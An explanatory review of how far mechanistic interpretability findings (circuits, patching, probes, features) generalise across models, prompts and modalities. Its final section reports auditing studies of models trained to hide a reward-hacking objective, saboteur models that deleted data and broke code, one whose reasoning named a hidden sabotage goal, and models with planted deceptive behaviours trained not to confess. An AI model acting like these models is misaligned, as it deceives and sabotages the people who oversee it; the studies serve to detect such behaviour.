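# How Far Interpretability Findings from One AI Model Hold for Other Models, Prompts and Modalities

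## What an interpretability finding is and what it could generalise to

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. A finding in this field is usually a claim that a particular part or pattern inside a model produces or encodes a particular behaviour. For example, researchers have reported which parts of a small language model pick the right name to end a sentence, and which pattern of activity makes a chatbot refuse a request. Most findings come from one model, tested on a modest set of cases with fixed wording. People who want to use a finding often need to know whether it also holds for newer models, for prompts phrased differently, or for images instead of text. How far it holds in those cases depends on exactly what the researchers found and how they found it.

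### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing two kinds of processing unit: attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it gives every earlier token a weight and brings in a mixture of information from those tokens according to their weights. The head is said to "attend" to the tokens with high weights. An MLP block processes each position separately.

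Both kinds of unit add their output to the vector they read instead of overwriting it. Each position therefore has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score, called a logit, for each token it could produce next. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next one.

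A model's components are its heads and MLP blocks, and its activations are the values inside it on a given input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, or 156 components in total. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts 234 in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. Since everything goes through the shared stream, an early component can feed any later one directly.

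### A circuit, and the task that made it famous

In the indirect object identification task, a model must complete a sentence with whichever of two names is not the giver. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should end in "Mary". This sentence comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. One such sentence is an item, and the fixed wording with slots for names, place and object is a template.

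Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated items from 15 templates and scored GPT-2 small by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 items the average was 3.56, and the right name came out ahead 99.3% of the time. They explained this with a circuit, a small set of components and connections said to carry out a task. Theirs has 26 attention heads, and its main line runs in three steps:

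1. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", register that this name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the next group of heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Other heads in the circuit provide input to these steps, act as backups for them, or push against the right answer. The account covers only attention. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running, but when they switched off every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

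### Activation patching

The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run and measures the effect on the output. For the Mary and John sentence it goes like this:

1. Take the original sentence as the clean prompt. Write a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect, here "Mary gave an apple to" in the second half, so that the right ending becomes "John".
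2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite the output of one head with the saved value. Everything after that head computes as usual.
4. Record how far the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" has moved.
5. Repeat for every component and for many pairs of prompts, and average.

A large drop suggests that the model needs the head for the task. One can also patch the other way, from the clean run into the corrupted one, and ask whether a single component is enough to bring the right answer back. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, gives the usual scale for this:

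restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 1.5 after the patch, the component restores (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75 of the behaviour.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that the two directions are not symmetric. If either of two heads could do a job alone, corrupting them one at a time changes nothing, so both look unimportant. In a similar case in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over the copying.

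The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much, because patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A head that registers "a name comes next" behaves the same way in both sentences above, so patching misses it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore hold that a patching result does not show how the model behaves on prompts other than those used to produce it. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which a different corrupted prompt for the same task led to a different circuit.

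### Attribution scores, the cheap approximation

Patching needs a separate run for each component on each item, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) sets out. With 1,000 items, GPT-2 small's 156 components already call for 156,000 patched runs, and researchers often want to test connections as well, which are far more numerous. So they commonly estimate the effect instead:

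attribution score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the activation changes. If an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.4, the score is (5 − 2) × −0.4 = −1.2, a predicted drop of 1.2 in the logit difference. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to score every component.

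However, the formula treats the effect as linear, and networks are not linear. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to connections and recovered known circuits better overall than an earlier patching-based search did. But in a small model that completes code documentation, the scores predicted the true patching effects only weakly (R² of 0.27). For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, found almost no correlation (0.006) between the scores and the effects of real patching. Their variant, which replaces the gradient with a less noisy backward signal, reached 0.956. A circuit based on attribution scores alone is therefore best treated as a list of candidates until someone tests them by patching.

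### Faithfulness and overlap

Two numbers recur in this literature. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's task behaviour that remains when everything outside a circuit is disabled. In the version Mueller and colleagues use,

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

where each term is a logit difference and "empty" is the model with all its components disabled. If the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 2.9 and the empty model 0.5, faithfulness is 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8.

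Wang and colleagues used a simpler version with no empty baseline. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. Leaving out the baseline makes little difference to the invented example above, where the score would rise from 0.80 to 0.83, but other choices can matter more. For example, researchers can disable a component by setting it to zero, to its average value, or to its value on another prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking variations in the procedure often changed the score significantly. Faithfulness scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

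Overlap compares two circuits by their parts. It is the Jaccard index:

overlap = components in both circuits / components in either circuit

If two circuits have four heads each and share two of them, their overlap is 2 / 6 = 0.33, although each shares half its heads with the other. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for the same tasks from the same models with two attribution methods, and the two methods' circuits overlapped by 0.23 on average. With one of those methods, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. At least in that case, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the task did.

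Using the index to compare two models requires an extra decision about which components to match, because head 6 of layer 9 in one model has no obvious counterpart in another. Two circuits can also do the same computation with parts that do not correspond.

### Directions, probes and features

Many findings describe a pattern in the activations without naming any components. One such pattern is a direction, a vector in activation space that tracks or controls a property. The standard example is the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes it by running a chat model on 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, averaging the activations at each prompt's last token within each set, subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one, and scaling the result to length 1. If each activation had only two numbers, a harmful average of (3, 1) and a harmless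 average of (1, 1) would give a difference of (2, 0) and a direction of (1, 0). Adding such a vector while a model runs is called steering. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), this made chat models refuse harmless requests, and removing the direction largely disabled refusal.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed probes of this sort. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, sums the products, averages over the tokens, and flags the request if the average exceeds a threshold. With weights of 0.5 and −1, an activation of (4, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1, which exceeds a threshold of 0.6. A successful probe shows that the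 activations contain the information, but establishing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

Features are the third common form of finding. Researchers first looked for them in neurons, the individual units of a layer. Some neurons do respond to a single feature, but others respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Networks seem to pack more features into a layer than it has neurons. To separate these features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It might rewrite one activation as 2.1 times feature 17 plus 0.8 times feature 402, with thousands of other features at zero. If all the texts that activate feature 17 repeat a name,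 a researcher may label it "repeated name". The label is only as reliable as the range of texts behind it, and the number 17 does not carry over to a dictionary trained on another model. Mueller and colleagues found that such features were no better than neurons for locating the variables a model computes with.

### How a language model takes in an image

A vision-language model combines a vision encoder, a bridge module and a large language model (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*). The encoder divides the image into patches and turns them into vectors. The bridge, or adapter, is often just a few MLP layers and maps these vectors into the space of the language model's token vectors. The resulting visual tokens are placed beside the text tokens in the input, and the language model, or decoder, processes both with the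 same attention heads and MLP blocks. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14, yields 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and so 576 visual tokens if the adapter keeps one per patch.

This layout is why a finding about text might carry over to images. The head that copies "Mary" is still present when the model processes an image. But a visual token need not resemble any word's vector, and Lin and colleagues list interpreting visual tokens in human terms among the problems that need new methods.

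### Four ways to extend a finding

Researchers may try to extend a finding to new items, new templates, new models or new modalities.

New items keep the wording of the prompts but change their content. For example, Mueller and colleagues hold back a test set whose names and objects do not appear in the public data. The model's measured success at the task can also change. GPT-2 small's success rate at indirect object identification is 99.3% when Wang and colleagues compare the two names, 92% when Mueller and colleagues let the model generate an answer, and 79.7% on the prompts in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

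New templates change the wording or layout. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions Mary again, so both names occur twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%. The circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so this failure was predictable. However, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", and the original analysis had not covered this behaviour.

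Wang and colleagues took a first look at a different model, GPT-2 medium. A few heads again acted directly on the output, but some of them did not attend to the names. Probes can transfer better between models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a probe for harmful requests, trained on a base model, separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well on two later versions of that model, in each of four model families. However, a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another, so a probe that works on a new model can still fail on new prompts.

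In a new modality, the input would be a photograph of Mary and John or a recording of the sentence. In 2025, Lin and colleagues still described extracting task circuits from multimodal models as an open problem.

### The universality hypothesis

The hope that findings carry over from one network to another is known as universality. In 2020 Olah and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, proposed it as the third of three claims about neural networks, all of which they labelled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, came from image classifiers. They found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four networks with different architectures, including AlexNet and InceptionV1. They wrote that a proper test would have to show that the same features form in many models, not just correlated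 ones (a fur detector and a dog detector respond to much the same pictures), and then that the same weights connect them.

Olah and colleagues argued that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and use it on any model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for a middle case, in which some lessons carry over and researchers must learn the rest afresh for each model.

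## What can be inferred from one model

Researchers need experiments on other models to learn which findings carry over. But they can settle some questions before running those experiments: what a single case can establish, how many cases a broader claim needs, and whether there is reason to expect models to agree.

### Three claims from one circuit

Three claims of very different reach might be drawn from Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small:

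- **About this model:** GPT-2 small completes the Mary and John sentence by detecting the repeated name and turning attention away from it.
- **About what can exist:** a transformer can learn to do the task this way.
- **About models in general:** language models do the task this way.

If the claim about GPT-2 small is true, the existence claim is true too, and no result from another model can overturn it. The general claim gets very little support, because other models may do the task differently. But a single counterexample can refute a general claim. For example, one model whose probe fails on new prompts refutes the claim that probes for harmful requests always work on new prompts.

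Even a claim about one model goes beyond the data, since researchers test some prompts and usually want to draw conclusions about others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", with refusal as the example. On the lowest rung, a probe predicts from some layer's activations whether the model will refuse, but an earlier layer might be driving both the activations and the refusal. On the middle rung, researchers overwrite the activations and the refusal rate changes. This shows that the intervention works under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the only refusal mechanism or that the result holds for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. The top rung concerns what change would have made the model refuse a particular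 prompt that got past it. Without a model of the underlying structure, the answer for that prompt does not extend to others.

An experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how easily a finding about one model can be overstated. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also held for rephrased questions and for ten new ones. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the preference barely changed. These neurons have nearly the same values whatever the question, so the model depends on them, but the test found no sign that they store the answers.

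*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream. The paper therefore distinguishes evidence that a part matters from evidence of what it does. A study with only the first kind of evidence has not yet identified a mechanism that could generalise.

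### Which models a general claim covers

A claim about models in general also needs to specify the population of models it covers. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) first defines a single member of such a population, a model instance, as a system with a particular architecture, particular initial parameters (the random values it has before training) and particular training data. Changing any of the three gives a different instance. For example, GPT-2 small retrained on the same text from new random values would be a different instance from the original.

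It is much less clear what population these instances are drawn from. It could be every transformer anyone might train, the chat models now in use, or next year's models. Trott finds no settled principles for judging whether a sample is representative. Cognitive science has a related problem because it has long relied on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries, but the population it studies is familiar. Researchers who study language models can only choose from those that exist, and mostly from those that developers have released. Research and commercial interests determined which models were built and released. A claim such as "decoder-only transformers of 1 to 10 billion parameters, trained mainly on English web text, have this circuit" is at least specific enough to check, unlike "transformers have this circuit".

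Trott argues that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how results resemble each other and differ, even if automated tools soon let them analyse each new model instead of generalising from earlier ones. Outsiders also cannot run such tools on a model whose weights the developer keeps private.

### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

Researchers who look at a second model have to decide what would count as finding the same mechanism, since its attention heads have no obvious counterparts in the first. Trott proposes five axes on which mechanisms in two models may correspond, and uses induction heads as the most promising case.

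Induction heads continue a sequence that has occurred before. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Curie". At each position, a previous-token head records the preceding token. The induction head uses these records to find the token that followed the earlier "Marie", which is "Curie", and copies it.

| Axis | What has to match | Induction heads |
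|---|---|---|
| Functional | The components do the same job, wherever they are | Present in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | They emerge at a similar point in training | Similar course of development across models |
| Positional | They sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way | Paired with previous-token heads, by definition |
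| Configurational | They occupy a similar region of weight space or activation space | No match reported by Trott |

If an induction head is defined partly by its partner head, the relational match is true by definition and adds no evidence. The developmental match does add evidence, because it could have failed. In Trott's measurements on small models, heads that attend to the previous token emerged at similar times in training but in different layers, so a mechanism can match across models on one axis but not on another.

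Trott holds that two mechanisms need to match only on the functional axis to count as doing the same thing. The other axes help describe how similar the mechanisms are and determine what a researcher can reuse. If two models match only in function, a researcher knows what to look for in the second model but still has to search all of it. If they also match in relative depth, the researcher can search a smaller part of the model.

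*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes a similar distinction between strong and weak universality. Under weak universality, models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns but may encode them differently. Detailed findings may then depend on the model family and the task, and even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to others.

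Induction heads may also be an unusually favourable case for generalising from one model. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and repeated sequences are common in text, so nearly any language model benefits from copying them. Trott suggests looking for other mechanisms with an equally direct link to the training objective. Refusing harmful requests has no such link, since developers add it in later training, in different ways.

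### How many models it takes

Suppose a share p of all models shows some effect, and researchers pick n models independently and at random. The chance that all n show the effect is p to the power n. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

If an effect is found in the only model tested, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of models that have it is 5%, so the result is compatible with an effect that only one model in twenty has. The bound rises to 55% with five successes out of five, 76% with 11 out of 11, and 92% with 36 out of 36. Reaching 95% takes 59 models without a failure. If one of the 11 models fails, the bound falls from 76% to 64%.

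Real studies rarely meet the conditions for this calculation. Researchers often choose a model because it performs the task well or because earlier work has already studied it in detail. If a team tries a method on three models and publishes only the one success, even the 5% is too generous.

### Why related models count for less

The formula also requires independent cases, and language models are rarely independent. A chat model and its base model share an architecture, initial parameters and most of their training data. Models of different sizes from one developer usually share a design and much of their data. Even rival developers use variants of the transformer and train on overlapping parts of the web.

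*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared how similarly language models represent the same inputs, using a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. Trained models scored 0.612 on average, and untrained ones scored 0.864. Untrained models have learned nothing, so a high score between two related models does not necessarily mean that both learned the same thing about the world.

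Suppose 36 models come from four families, and models in the same family always agree. The study then has four independent cases, and the lower bound falls from 92% to 0.05^(1/4), or 47%. In practice, models in the same family agree often but not always, so the true bound is somewhere between the two. Researchers therefore usually learn more by adding a model from a new family than by adding another size from a family they already have.

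### More items or more models

Many findings are matters of degree, such as how much a component contributes to a behaviour. The question is then how precisely a study estimates the average effect. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 0.30 between models, 0.20 between templates within a model, and 0.40 between items within a template. If a study uses M models, T templates for each model and I items for each template, its standard error is

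√(0.30² / M + 0.20² / (M × T) + 0.40² / (M × T × I))

With one model, one template and 200 items, the standard error is √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.0008) = 0.36. Raising the number of items to 20,000 leaves it at 0.36, because almost all of the error comes from the choice of model and template.

A design with ten models, five templates newly drawn for each model, and four items per template also uses 200 runs, but its standard error is √(0.009 + 0.0008 + 0.0008) = 0.10.

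The best design depends on which claim the researchers want to make. For a claim about one particular model, the variation between models drops out of the formula:

| Design, 200 runs each | Standard error for this model | Standard error for models in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 1 template, 200 items | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 model, 50 templates, 4 items each | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 10 models from 2 families, 5 templates each, 4 items each | – | 0.19 |
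| 10 unrelated models, 5 templates each, 4 items each | – | 0.10 |

The row with two families is calculated on the assumption that two thirds of the variance between models lies between families. Someone auditing a single model should use the runs to cover more templates, and someone who wants a general claim should use them to cover more unrelated models.

In the design with one model and one template, an error bar computed from the 200 items alone would be 0.03. That is correct for new items in the same template and model, but about twelve times too small for a claim about models in general.

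### The case for expecting models to agree

This arithmetic assumes that researchers know nothing in advance about how alike the cases are. If they know the cases are very similar, one can be enough. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can predict it for other samples of the same compound. Patients vary more, so a doctor who sees one recover after taking a drug cannot say much about the next. How much researchers can infer from one language model therefore depends on whether models are more like samples of a compound or more like patients.

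The best-known argument that they are alike is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, and even on different modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons:

- **More tasks:** fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for few, so broad training leaves models less room to differ.
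- **More capacity:** if there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to come close to it.
- **Simplicity:** deep networks favour simple solutions, and large ones may do so more strongly.

To test the idea, they took captioned images from Wikipedia. They used a vision model to find each image's nearest neighbours among the other images, and a language model to find each caption's nearest neighbours among the other captions. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. If each list has ten entries and two of them match, the score is 0.2. Better language models had higher scores when compared with vision models, even though the two kinds of model were trained on different kinds of data.

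However, the highest agreement was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real difference. They also note that their mathematical argument strictly applies only when each modality captures all the information in the world, and that special-purpose systems might not converge. Researchers' shared preference for human-like systems could also produce some of the convergence.

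Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested whether this trend is real in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, and showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models share nothing. Wider models get higher CKA scores by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, recomputed the score each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, which compares the whole arrangement of inputs, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. The same inflation may explain part of the high score for untrained models above.

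Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Back into Plato's Cave* that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. When they enlarged the set of possible neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million, the models' agreement on the ten nearest fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small set, any picture of a car may be the nearest neighbour of another simply because nothing is closer. In a large set, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for the vision model but a caption about the same make for the language model. Agreement held steady when the number of neighbours compared grew along with the set.

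The dispute continues. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models increasingly agree on which inputs are linked, both locally and across the whole set, but much less on exact distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that most of this apparent agreement across the whole set repeats agreement on nearest neighbours. But they also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend just because it is applied to the best-matching layers. At fixed layers, the trend with language-model size kept its direction, so they consider convergence of the whole arrangement an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

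The hypothesis is less useful for interpretability than its name suggests. The studies most consistently find that capable models group inputs in broadly similar ways. This gives some reason to expect that a property readable from one model's activations can also be read from another's. But two models can compute similar groupings with different parts, so it gives little reason to expect them to share a circuit. *Convergence Without Understanding* also found the similarity mostly in the layers that process the input, before the layers that determine the answer.

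### The case against: many explanations for one behaviour

The opposing argument starts with a single model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability allow only one explanation of a behaviour. The paper applies the concept of identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it.

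They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit:

1. They ran each subnetwork alone, with everything else removed. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.
2. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations. There were about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.
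3. They also started from the other end, with two candidate algorithms, and searched for places in the network that behaved as each algorithm predicted under intervention. They found 159 perfect placements, with some for both algorithms.

Algorithms that produce identical outputs can use different intermediate steps. For example, one can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

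A task with only four possible inputs provides little evidence for choosing between interpretations. Méloux and colleagues partly tested whether larger networks on richer tasks have fewer possible interpretations, and still found many. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

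Language models are too large for a complete count, but researchers have found similar cases in them. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for subnetworks that do indirect object identification, penalising any overlap with a subnetwork they had already found. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each preferred the right name 100% of the time. The two share 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist when the model runs normally.

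GPT-2 evidently contains two nearly separate subnetworks that can each do the task in isolation, but the results do not quite establish that the intact model uses both. Removing the smaller subnetwork and keeping everything else cut accuracy to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of the larger subnetwork's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to the larger subnetwork, or it does the task only when the rest of the model is switched off.

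Yavuz tested smaller groups of neurons in three model families, using questions that took two steps. In one, the model had to identify Simba to reach the answer, Scar. Copying in the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question, which asks only for the first step, usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In some cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 3 of 10 such cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. It was more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the data. A smaller change can also overturn an answer the model is less sure of, so more subsets will be able to do it.

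Circuits with different components can implement the same mechanism. In Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits that differed in structure but could replace one another. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. These findings fit weak universality and suggest that the steps of a computation are more likely to generalise than a list of attention heads.

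Whether the lack of a unique explanation matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the model, even if other explanations would work equally well. Physicists similarly use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics. The lack of uniqueness matters a great deal when researchers compare models. If two searches of the same model can return different circuits, finding different circuits in two models does not show that the models work differently. Researchers first need to know how much the circuits differ when they repeat the search on one model.

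The toy networks also offer a rough check on two of the reasons Huh and colleagues give for convergence between models. Méloux and colleagues found fewer valid explanations as they increased the number of logic gates a network was trained on from one to four, which fits the argument that training on more tasks leads to convergence. But the number of explanations grew with network size, which fits poorly with the argument that greater capacity leads to convergence. The comparison is loose because Huh and colleagues discuss similarity between models, while Méloux and colleagues counted explanations within one model. Language models are far larger than these networks and trained on far more varied tasks, and the toy results do not show which effect is stronger at that scale.

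## Audits of single models and what their reports support

An auditor examines one model to learn whether it has some property or behaviour, such as a hidden goal, and makes no claim about other models. An audit report is like a medical case report, in which a doctor describes one patient's symptoms, tests and diagnosis. Such a report can show that a condition exists and that a certain test revealed it, but not how common the condition is or how often the test misses it.

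### A hidden objective with a known answer

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

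Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes the same exercise with AI agents in place of the teams. Agents can repeat the exercise because they can start afresh each time, whereas people can't once they know the answer. With no fixed list of test items, each agent wrote its own prompts, chatted with the model, searched the model's training data and used interpretability tools. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing.

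A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, and the success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings. The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to success. Since the model and its flaw were the same in every run, the investigation alone determined whether a run succeeded. A published audit usually describes one investigation, and at a 13% success rate, about seven in eight would have missed the objective.

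Anthropic cautions that the agents may succeed less often in other cases, because it developed them on the same exercise it used to test them. It also notes that the agents lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so the tools that helped them might not help human auditors.

### A blind test of a pre-release audit

Anthropic also audits its models before release. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a light version of that audit works. This version examines what models write and do, not their activations, but the test gives an unusually clear measure of what an audit can catch.

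The audit covered three saboteurs and two benign models for comparison. The saboteurs were trained from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had inside knowledge of Anthropic, and they deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers when working for the company. They were not trained to hide what they were doing. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the five models, starting from about 700 instructions. Many of the conversations were multi-step coding tasks. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to study the results, and classified all five correctly.

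On its own, the automated agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts for the other two contained clear evidence, and in one of them the model's written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic. But all five models misbehaved in many minor ways, and the agent's summaries and average scores obscured the few serious cases. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

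Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. They do not extend this conclusion to subtle or concealed sabotage. They note that the saboteurs misbehaved on some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch.

### Reading activations before a release

For the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the tool they used. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into an English description, and consists of two copies of the model under study:

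1. The verbalizer receives an activation from the residual stream and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

For example, a description that mentions the user's occupation may help the reconstructor if the activation encodes that occupation. In the audit, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its output. This matters because a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

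Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented these results as case studies and checked them by, for example, using other interpretability methods and varying the prompts. The case studies support a claim about Opus 4.6 in the conversations examined. An auditor would need a representative sample of conversations to estimate how often the model takes a conversation for a test.

The additional checks are essential because training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, and a false statement can help it too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested descriptions of activations from two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Readers of the descriptions could pick out the conversation an activation came from, but they could barely distinguish a true account of the model from fluent false ones. Readers of the transcript almost always could. Two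 other tools for reading activations also fell short of the transcript on this test.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended these autoencoders to use activations from several layers and positions, and reduced the number of false claims they make. They tested them on auditing tasks such as recognising that a hint had misled the model. Every score improved early in training, but long training could make some worse. A low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that an autoencoder is good for auditing.

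A verbalizer can remain useful after a developer updates a model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), verbalizers without further training recovered words that fine-tuned models had learned to conceal.

### One procedure repeated over 56 models

To learn how often an auditing method works, researchers have to test it on many models whose hidden behaviour they already know. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench for this purpose. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious model with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations on AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave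 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model in every run, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

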